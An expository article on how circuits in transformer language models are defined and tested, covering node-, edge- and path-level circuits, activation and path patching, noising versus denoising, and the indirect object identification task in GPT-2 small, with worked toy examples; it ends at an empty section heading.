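# Defining and comparing circuits in transformer language models

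## A transformer as a graph of components and connections

In neural network research, a circuit is a small part of a model's internal computation that accounts for one of the model's behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers find circuits by overwriting values inside the model while it runs and watching how the output changes. They disagree about whether a circuit consists of components, connections between components, or whole paths from the input to the output. All three definitions treat the model as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). More than one graph can correctly describe a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models.

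The word "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a vision model one small piece at a time, roughly as biologists study cells. They defined a circuit as a set of features (directions in a layer that respond to, say, curves or dog heads) plus the weights joining them. They argued that true statements about a whole network are very hard to establish, but a claim about a dozen features can be falsified, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would help explain present safety problems and anticipate those of later models. Since then,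 the nodes of a circuit have usually been whole blocks of the network instead of single features. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the word for a small selection of components and connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model, or at least recover much of its score. They accept that what counts as a circuit will vary with the method.

### From tokens to logits

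A transformer language model takes a text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token in the text into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in GPT-2 small) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately at each position. Every component adds its output to the stream, and every later component reads from it.

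GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but much of the circuit literature is about it. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position *i* with the keys at position *i* and all earlier positions, by taking dot products, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is a weighted average of the values, passed through a fourth matrix:

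output at *i* = *W*_O · Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *W*_V · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the stream at position *j*. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and *W*_V and *W*_O determine what information it carries over. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the final "to" might put most of its attention weight on "Mary" and add a vector to the stream at "to" that makes "Mary" more likely to be the next word.

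An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix.

The input to each head and MLP layer is the stream after layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, rescales the vector to a standard size and applies a learned linear adjustment. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

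### Three drawings of the same computation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three equivalent ways to draw a transformer as a graph. The ordinary drawing goes layer by layer, and each component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. This drawing has no edges between individual heads, because each head's output is summed with all the others in the residual stream.

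A sum can be written out term by term, though. The stream that the heads of layer ℓ read is

*x* = starting vector + all head outputs from layers 1 to ℓ−1 + all MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ−1

A head is a function of this total, so it is also a function of the separate terms. In the second drawing, each term has its own arrow, so every component has an arrow to the output and to every later component, however many layers lie between them. An MLP layer comes after the heads in its own layer, so it receives their outputs too. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no arrows between them. Each arrow is a connection, meaning the contribution that one component's output makes to the input of one later component.

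Attention heads can be separate nodes because a layer's attention output is the sum of independent outputs from its heads. The usual description of attention stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products gives exactly the same answer.

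Components in a transformer often use outputs from several layers earlier, so the graph needs arrows between distant layers. *A Mathematical Framework* gave a reason to expect this by showing that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights" between the two, at any distance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all the ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 and kept 1,051 links out of 28,512 candidates. The median link spans five layers, and a graph that connected only adjacent layers would miss most of the links. The median for all the pairs that could have been linked is four layers, so the links tend to be slightly longer than that full set.

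The third drawing is a tree that separates every path from input to output. A toy model with one head and one MLP layer shows how this differs from the second drawing, which has six connections for this model. The input connects to the head, the MLP layer and the output, the head connects to the MLP layer and the output, and the MLP layer connects to the output. These connections form four paths from input to output. One goes straight to the output, one goes through only the head, one through only the MLP layer, and one through the head and then the MLP layer. In the tree, the head appears twice, with one copy feeding the MLP layer and the other feeding the output, and each copy has its own copy of the input.

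The number of paths in a tree grows exponentially with the number of layers. Within one layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them all (13 options), and can then go through the MLP layer or skip it (2 options). That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths across the 12 layers, about 95 quadrillion, even without distinguishing token positions. Miller and colleagues left the tree out of their experiments because of this growth.

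All three drawings give the same output when the model runs unmodified, but they differ in the changes an experimenter can make. In the ordinary drawing, changing a component's output changes it for every later component that receives it. The second drawing allows a change for only one of those components, and the tree allows a change along only one path.

The effects of separate inputs don't necessarily add up, even though the inputs do. An MLP layer, for example, applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, which mixes them. Layer normalisation is a smaller complication. Its rescaling depends on the whole sum, so changing one term also changes the scale of all the others. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights and treat the scale as a variable factor on each path, which makes it harder to compare paths through different layers. The graph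 is still exact if each node includes its own normalisation step.

### Counting the connections

In GPT-2 small, the second drawing has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. If each head has a single input, the connections can be counted as follows, with layers numbered from 1 to 12.

| Receiver | Connections into one receiver in layer *i* | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 13(*i* − 1) + 1 | 12 × (13 × 66 + 12) = 10,440 |
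| MLP layers | 13*i* | 13 × 78 = 1,014 |
| Output | (one receiver, after layer 12) | 12 × 13 + 1 = 157 |
| All | | 11,611 |

In a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP, a head in layer *i* receives the model's input and the outputs of the 13 components in each of the *i* − 1 earlier layers. That is 1 + 13(*i* − 1) connections per head, or 10,440 for all the heads. The MLP in layer *i* receives the input, the outputs of the 12*i* heads in its own and earlier layers, and the outputs of the *i* − 1 earlier MLPs. That is 13*i* connections, or 1,014 for all the MLPs. The model's output receives the input and the outputs of all 156 components, which adds 157 connections and brings the total to 11,611.

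Published figures are often larger. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) both give 32,491 connections for the same model, because they count a head's query, key and value inputs separately (3 × 10,440 + 1,014 + 157). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also gives each token position its own set of nodes, and its graph has about 593,000 connections on average for one family of prompts. A graph could even treat every addition and multiplication as a node. A claim that a circuit contains "2% of the edges" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which graph was used.

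### The indirect object task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The prompt mentions two people, then repeats one of the names as the giver of something. The model should continue with the other name. A simple procedure can do this by listing the names so far, striking out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The task appealed to researchers partly because they knew in advance what a readable algorithm for it could look like.

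Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position. Each template comes in two versions, which differ in the order of the right answer (A) and the repeated name (B).

| Name order | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
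| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC (corrupted) | When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to | none |

With both orders, a model can't succeed just by always copying the first name, because it would be right on every ABBA prompt but wrong on every BABA prompt.

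The first two rows are clean prompts, which call for the behaviour. The third is a corrupted prompt, which keeps the template but uses three different, unrelated names. Its grammar still calls for a name at the end, but no name occurs twice, so the prompt doesn't determine which name it should be. Values computed on such a prompt encode the sentence structure but not the information needed to solve the task. Hanna and colleagues instead change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

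The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Because softmax uses exponentials, this equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, however, so a good deal of probability goes to words that are neither name. The logit difference does not measure this, because it only compares "Mary" with "John".

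### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing the values there so as to remove the information they carry, and then measure the task score again. Faithfulness is how closely the result matches the normal model. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised formula:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

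In their set-up, the replacement values come from corrupted prompts, so ablating every connection is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. That run gives the fully ablated score. A circuit with no effect gets 0 and the full model gets 1.

The IOI work used a simpler ratio, circuit score divided by full model score. The IOI circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. The two formulas agree when the fully ablated score is zero, which should be nearly true for IOI, since the corrupted prompts favour neither name. They can disagree badly on other tasks. For example, if the task is to choose between "are" and "is", and the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite verb, the full model might score 3 and the fully ablated model −3. A circuit that scores 0 is halfway between these scores, so the normalised formula gives it 0.5, while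 the simple ratio gives it 0.

Both numbers can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The simple ratio is negative when the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The normalised ratio is negative when the circuit does worse than no circuit, which can happen if the parts left intact push the output towards the wrong answer. Scores can exceed 1 because the full model also contains parts that work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit, and guessed that these heads limit the loss when the model makes a mistake.

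A score of 1.13 is therefore no better than 0.87. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness by the absolute gap between circuit and model, which treats the two scores alike. For a related reason, Hanna and colleagues select connections by the size of their effect, regardless of its sign. Selecting only the helpful connections would give a better-performing circuit, but would leave out connections that matter because they lower performance.

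## Patching a component, a connection or a path

A faithfulness score tests a circuit that someone has already proposed. Researchers usually find a circuit's parts by patching, which means overwriting an internal value in one run of the model with a value from another run. They can patch a component's whole output, one connection or one path. Results for the same component can differ depending on which of these they patch and which run supplies the value.

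### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching overwrites a component's whole output. On the IOI task it goes like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the experimenter saves every component's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and the experimenter saves the outputs again.
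3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts once more, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the other prompt. All later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream, and the experimenter records the new logit difference.

Only the third run changes from one component to the next, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one by one takes 146 runs per pair of prompts.

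Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching in outputs from another prompt to setting outputs to zero, because a well-matched pair of prompts isolates one piece of information. For example, swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. A component that only detects that the text is English has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. However, this means patching can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts.

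### Noising and denoising

The third run can go in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run, and is the same thing as resample ablation. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run. If S is the task score, the two effects of a component *h* are:

noising effect = S(clean run) − S(clean run with *h* corrupted)

denoising effect = S(corrupted run with *h* clean) − S(corrupted run)

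A large noising effect does not imply a large denoising effect, or vice versa. A large noising effect shows that *h* is necessary, in the sense that the model does worse without the clean output of *h* even when everything else starts out clean. A large denoising effect shows that this clean output is sufficient to restore some of the behaviour when everything else starts out corrupted.

Denoising shows sufficiency only in a weak sense, because a clean value carries the results of all the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or either word's starting vector breaks the behaviour. Only denoising the neuron restores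 it, because the neuron's clean output already includes the effect of the head. In the extreme case, denoising the final state of the residual stream would restore any behaviour completely without revealing where it came from.

The faithfulness tests described earlier noise everything outside the circuit at once. If the score barely changes, the circuit is sufficient. Noising therefore gives evidence about whether the overwritten parts are necessary and whether the remaining parts are sufficient.

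### AND and OR

Suppose that components A and B each write 1 to the stream on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A third component, C, reads their sum and is the only one of the three connected to the output. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build toy transformers of this kind using ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. C outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 if it computes ReLU(A + B − 1), and when at least one input is 1 if it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). In a third case, which they call ADDER, C outputs the sum.

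| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of C with A and B clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of C with only one of them clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of C with neither clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B gives the same results as A. In the AND case, noising either input breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. An experimenter who only denoises, one component at a time, would find C but miss both of its inputs. In the OR case, an experimenter who only noises would also find C but miss both inputs, because the input left clean is enough to preserve C's output.

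GPT-2 small has OR-type redundancy. Three of its heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the end of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. Noising usually still detects some effect in such cases, since compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss, leaving 30% of the original effect visible.

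The gap between the two effects has a name in statistics. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = S(clean run) − S(corrupted run with *h* clean) − S(clean run with *h* corrupted) + S(corrupted run)

This quantity measures how much the effect of *h* depends on the state of the rest of the model. For input A, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND case, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR case, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the ADDER case.

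In real models the term can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Denoising head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0), one of the name movers, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29, which put it twelfth. Conversely, nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising.

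Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.51, where 1 means identical rankings. It rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, and fell to 0.15 for the three-name prompts in GPT-2 medium. The interaction shrinks when the two prompts produce similar internal values, and is zero when the later layers respond linearly to the changes. The direction of patching therefore matters least for similar prompts, but patching between them can miss parts of the mechanism. With swapped names, noising ranked all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help locate the repeated name, below the top 26.

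*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of the OR result for an idealised model. With two or more redundant parts, patching any one of them may flip the model's decision even if ablating any one of them never does. A component with no noising effect may therefore still matter, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also cautions. Testing both directions helps, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that an ablation result only establishes the effect of one kind of edit on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the behaviour has a unique location.

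### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues sort the connections of a circuit by searching for the circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

The labels were checked on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same receiver. The table gives the receiver's remaining effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ).

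| Label | Both connections kept | One cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

Part of this pattern follows from the sorting rule, since a connection gets the OR label partly because cutting it alone does little. Cutting both connections is more informative, because it shows that an OR pair matters even though neither connection seems to matter when cut alone. Chen and colleagues also found that AND connections into one receiver tend to come from heads with different roles, while OR connections nearly always come from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since used the same sorting to study models that undergo further training.

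The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the denoising circuit left out, and these will be mislabeled as AND. Three labels also can't describe every relationship. Chen and colleagues give the example of XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. If both inputs go from 1 to 0, the output of an XOR gate is 0 before and after, but changing either input alone flips it. Noising and denoising would each detect both connections, so the rule would label them ADDER.

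Single-head scores have a similar problem, which only patching groups of heads together revealed. A negative interaction suggests that a head is a backup, and four of the backup name movers have one. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that also ablating the main name movers barely changed the noising effect of three of these four heads, so those three are not simple OR partners of the name movers. Another backup head, 10.2, had an interaction close to zero, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

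### Total and direct effect

Activation patching also doesn't show how much of a component's effect on the output is direct and how much passes through later components. Suppose that noising component A lowers the logit difference by 2. A's entire effect might pass through a later component B, or A might add 3 directly and subtract 1 through B.

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, which is the change in score when its output changes and everything after it responds. Its direct effect is the change in score when only its own term in the final residual stream changes. In the example, the total effect is 2 in both cases, but the direct effect is 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. If the effects of different routes aren't additive, this subtraction won't give the same number as patching the indirect routes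 on their own.

Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where "total effect" usually means the effect of changing the whole input. For a language model, that would be the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A direct effect can also be measured on something other than the output, such as the query of a later head.

### Path patching in four passes

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. The method needs a sender, which is one attention head *h*, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure has four passes through the model:

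- **Pass A.** The model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter saves all the outputs.
- **Pass B.** The model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter saves all the outputs.
- **Pass C.** The model processes the clean prompt again. The experimenter gives *h* its output from pass A and freezes every other head at its output from pass B. MLP layers and layer normalisations are free to respond to the change in *h*. The experimenter saves the value that each receiver would now get.
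- **Pass D.** The model processes the clean prompt a last time, with the values from pass C written into the receivers. Nothing else stays frozen, so all later components respond as usual. The drop in logit difference measures the importance of the route from *h* to the receivers.

Freezing in pass C blocks every route from *h* through another head to a receiver. Pass D then lets the altered receiver have its full effect on the rest of the model. When the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last normalisation and the logits come after it, so the result is the direct effect of *h* on the output.

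Pass C recomputes the MLP layers, so the "direct" effect of *h* here includes routes through MLP layers but not through other heads. In GPT-2 small, 12 MLP layers lie between a first-layer head and the final stream. A route can go through or skip each of them, so the head's "direct" effect covers 2¹² = 4,096 paths.

One receiver can come before another, as in Wang and colleagues' example, where head 0.1 is the sender and heads 2.0 and 3.1 are the receivers. In pass D, changing the input of 2.0 changes its output, but this doesn't affect the patched input of 3.1, because the experimenter overwrites that input with the value saved in pass C.

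Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first made the final stream the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference, and they called these heads the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused large increases. They then made the name movers' queries the receivers and found four more heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four made the name movers pay more attention to the repeated name, so these four heads normally steer attention away from it. This establishes a chain of influence, whereas activation patching would only show that all of these heads matter.

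### Patching any set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any number of paths from the input to the output. Each hypothesis consists of a graph of the model, a set *P* of important paths, a distribution of pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, and a measure δ of how different two outputs are. The claim is that only the paths in *P* matter for how the output depends on the input.

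To test it, they use the tree form of the graph. They give the clean input to the copies of the input on important paths and the corrupted input to all the others. Take a model with a first component *f*₀ and a second component *f*₁, where both also add their outputs to the final stream:

G(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path. Numbering the copies gives

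G_T(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

Here *x*₃ is the copy of the input that feeds the path through both components. To test the claim that only this path is unimportant, the experimenter sets *x*₃ to the corrupted input and the other three copies to the clean input.

For example, suppose *f*₀(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*₁(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 1), with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The normal output is *f*₁(3) + 2 + 1 = 5, and the corrupted output is 0. With only *x*₃ corrupted, the output is *f*₁(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 3. This is 2 below the normal output, so the hypothesis leaves 2 of the total gap of 5 unexplained.

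Averaged over many pairs of inputs, the first gap is the average unexplained effect (AUE) and the second is the average total effect (ATE). The final score is

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

which is 60% in this example. The normalised faithfulness formula has the same form, but it compares average scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the size of the gap for each pair of inputs before averaging, so an output that is too high on one prompt can't cancel out one that is too low on another.

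They tried this on induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the usual explanation, one head records at each token which token came before it, and a later head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. In a small two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28% of the effect of the two induction heads. The researchers then added paths for information that other first-layer heads pass along, for matches longer than one token, and for one head's tendency to copy words that often recur. This raised the figure to 73.5%.

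A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any set of paths that includes a majority of the voters scores 100%, so including the rest doesn't raise the score.

### Patching one connection

Edge patching changes one connection and leaves the sending component's other connections alone. To patch the connection from *i* to *j*, the experimenter could rebuild the whole input of *j* from its separate terms. But the input is a sum, so it is enough to add the difference between two outputs:

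new input of *j* = current input of *j* + (corrupted output of *i* − current output of *i*)

The experimenter adds the difference before the layer normalisation of *j*, which then acts on the new total. To patch many connections at once, the experimenter adds one difference for each connection. The "current" output must come from the patched run, because earlier patches may have changed it. One corrupted run and one patched run are enough for any number of connections, which helps automated searches that test thousands of them.

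Patching every outgoing connection of a component *i* gives the same result as patching the component itself. In both cases, each receiver gets a sum in which the corrupted output of *i* replaces the current one. Since *i* affects the model only through these sums, all later values agree too. In the example above, corrupting the connection from *f*₀ to *f*₁ gives 3. Corrupting the connection from *f*₀ to the output as well gives *f*₁(0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 1, which is also the result of patching *f*₀. The equivalence requires patching all the connections, including those to the output and to the query, key and value of each later head.

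Patching every connection into a component has the same effect as patching the component's output, provided all the replacement values come from a single corrupted run. The component then receives the same input as in that run, so it produces the same output. The two are generally not equivalent if the replacement values are averages, because a nonlinear component's output on an average input usually differs from its average output.

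### When connections and paths give the same result

Corrupting the connection from *f*₀ to *f*₁ gave 3, and so did corrupting the path through *f*₀ and *f*₁. The results match because only one path uses that connection. In general, patching a set of connections is the same as corrupting every path that uses at least one of them. The paths that stay clean are exactly those that can be built from the unpatched connections. Edge patching can therefore test a hypothesis about paths only if its important paths are all the paths that can be built from some set of connections.

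Many sets of paths don't have this form. Suppose the model also has a third component, *f*₂, which reads from *f*₁ and writes to the output. An experimenter might want to corrupt the path *f*₀ → *f*₁ → output but keep *f*₀ → *f*₁ → *f*₂ → output clean. Patching the connection from *f*₀ to *f*₁ changes what both *f*₂ and the output receive from *f*₁. Patching the connection from *f*₁ to the output also corrupts the path on which *f*₁ reads the input directly. The test needs two versions of *f*₁, one with the clean value of *f*₀ and one with the corrupted value, and only the tree provides both.

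For a single receiver in a model with only attention heads, Wang and colleagues' path patching is equivalent to edge patching, because freezing all the other heads leaves only one connection free to change. In GPT-2 small, at least one MLP layer lies between any head and any head in a later layer, so path patching also includes routes through MLPs that edge patching leaves out.

Later papers don't always distinguish path patching from edge patching. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), a study of a transformer that ranks documents for search, describes path patching as freezing all activations other than the sender and recomputing the receiver. Taken literally, this procedure also freezes the MLP layers, which makes it edge patching. The "direct effect" of one head on another can therefore cover different sets of paths in different papers.

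## Circuits defined by components, by connections and by paths

Researchers can patch components, connections or paths, so a circuit can be a list of any of the three. They test a circuit by ablating everything that isn't on its list. A list of connections is more specific than a list of components, and a list of paths can be more specific still.

### The three definitions

A node-level circuit is a set *S* of components that always includes the model's input and output. To test it, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces the output of every component outside *S* with that component's output on the corrupted prompt. Components in *S* compute as usual from the inputs they receive. Proposing *S* as a circuit means claiming that the behaviour survives when only these components can respond to the clean prompt, without specifying which of them send information to which.

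An edge-level circuit is a set *K* of connections. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, test such a set by overwriting every connection outside it. A component *j* then receives

input of *j* = Σ (current output of *i*, if *i* → *j* is in *K*) + Σ (corrupted output of *i*, if *i* → *j* is not in *K*)

The claim is that the behaviour persists when clean information can travel only over the connections in *K*. Two components can both belong to the circuit even if clean information can't travel between them. Defining a circuit by its connections is now common. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of connections, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) represents one as a list with a 1 for each connection that stays clean and a 0 for each that doesn't. *Query Circuits*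 (2025) doesn't list the components, because the connections already imply them.

A path-level circuit is a set *P* of complete paths from input to output. The claim is that the behaviour survives when clean information can travel only along the paths in *P*. The tree-based test described earlier checks this by using the corrupted input on every other path.

### A component whose connections cancel

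Suppose a model has two components, A and B. A outputs *a* = input. B reads the input and A's output, and outputs *b* = 2 × input − *a*. The model's output is *a* + *b*. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, so *a* and *b* are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Change to the clean run | Output receives from A | Output receives from B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
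| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut input → A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut input → B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cut A → B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cut A → output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut B → output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating A leaves the output at 2. The output loses the 1 that A sends directly, but B no longer subtracts *a*, so B's contribution rises by 1. As a component, A looks irrelevant. But cutting only A → output lowers the output to 1, and cutting only A → B raises it to 3. Both connections matter, but ablating A removes them together, and their effects cancel.

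The smallest faithful circuit leaves A out under either definition. The node-level circuit {B} and the edge-level circuit with only input → B and B → output both give 2. Each circuit is sufficient without A, but it would be wrong to conclude that A does nothing in the normal run or that it would still be irrelevant if B changed. With B already ablated, ablating A lowers the output from 1 to 0.

In a linear model like the one in this example, an important component always has at least one important outgoing connection. The effect of ablating the component is the sum of the effects of cutting its outgoing connections one at a time, so if the sum is nonzero, at least one term must be too. B, for instance, has only one outgoing connection, which has the same effect as B itself. But a component with important connections need not be important itself, as A shows. In a nonlinear model, the connections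 of an important component may be important only as a set. If a component feeds both inputs of an OR gate, ablating it breaks the behaviour, but cutting either connection alone changes nothing.

Two important components also need not have an important connection between them. Suppose B's output were 2 × input, whatever A's output. The clean output would be 3, ablating A would give 2, and ablating B would give 1. Both components would be important, but cutting A → B would change nothing. In the original example, A → B is important even though A is not.

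### From components to connections and back

A set of components *S* induces the set of all connections in the graph that have both ends in *S*. The node-level test of *S* and the edge-level test of these induced connections give the same result if they use the same replacement values. In both tests, each member of *S* receives the current outputs of other members and replaced outputs from everything else, so what the components outside *S* compute has no effect. Every node-level circuit is therefore also an edge-level circuit.

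Conversely, a circuit defined by its connections includes the components at their ends. When the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt, this excludes any component that lacks an intact incoming or outgoing connection. Without an intact incoming connection, a component produces its corrupted output, so cutting its outgoing connections changes nothing, and a component with no intact outgoing connection can't affect anything. This is consistent with Hanna and colleagues' definition of a circuit as a subgraph that connects the inputs to the logits.

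Going from components to connections and back returns the original components. Going from connections to components and back can add connections that weren't there. In the example, five sets of connections use both A and B and have no dead ends:

| Connections cut | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A → B | 3 |
| A → output | 1 |
| input → B | 0 |
| input → B and A → output | −1 |

All five rows have the same components, A and B. These components induce the full set of connections, so converting any row to components and back produces the first row. A circuit that gave 3 or −1 becomes one that gives 2.

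Tests can sometimes identify a circuit's components without identifying the connections among them. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, scores candidate circuits by swapping clean and corrupted values between the circuit and the rest of the network. One set of components scored better than all the others, but the leading sets of connections among those components tied, even though some of them weren't subsets of one another.

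Keeping a set of connections also keeps every path made up entirely of those connections, but many sets of paths can't be selected this way. For instance, when four paths run through a component with two incoming and two outgoing connections, cutting connections can produce only 10 of the 16 possible sets of paths. In the example with A and B, each of the three paths has a connection that no other path uses, so cutting connections can produce all eight sets.

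### Why the IOI circuit has arrows but the test removes heads

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph with nodes and edges, and their diagram of the IOI circuit has arrows between groups of heads. But they define the circuit's output by knocking out every node outside it, where a node is one head at one token position. They also remove nodes to test whether the circuit is complete (it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task) and minimal (it contains no irrelevant ones).

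These descriptions are formally compatible. Wang and colleagues call the circuit an "induced subgraph", which in graph theory means a set of nodes together with every edge between them. Under this definition, choosing the heads also determines the connections, and removing all other heads is the right test.

The arrows come from a different experiment, path patching, which showed, for example, that certain heads affect the name movers' queries. This is evidence that those connections matter, but not that the connections missing from the diagram don't. The test of heads leaves the missing connections working, along with every MLP layer. Wang and colleagues found that the model can't do the task if they knock out all the MLP layers after the first. The circuit's 87% score therefore supports the list of heads, given intact MLP layers, but not the claim that information travels only along the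 arrows.

Miller and colleagues read the IOI circuit as a set of connections. They argue that anyone who specifies a circuit this way should test it by cutting connections, which gives a different score from testing components. They found the same mismatch in the "docstring" circuit, which completes documentation for Python functions in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers also specified connections but tested only components.

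### Turning a ranking of components into a ranking of connections

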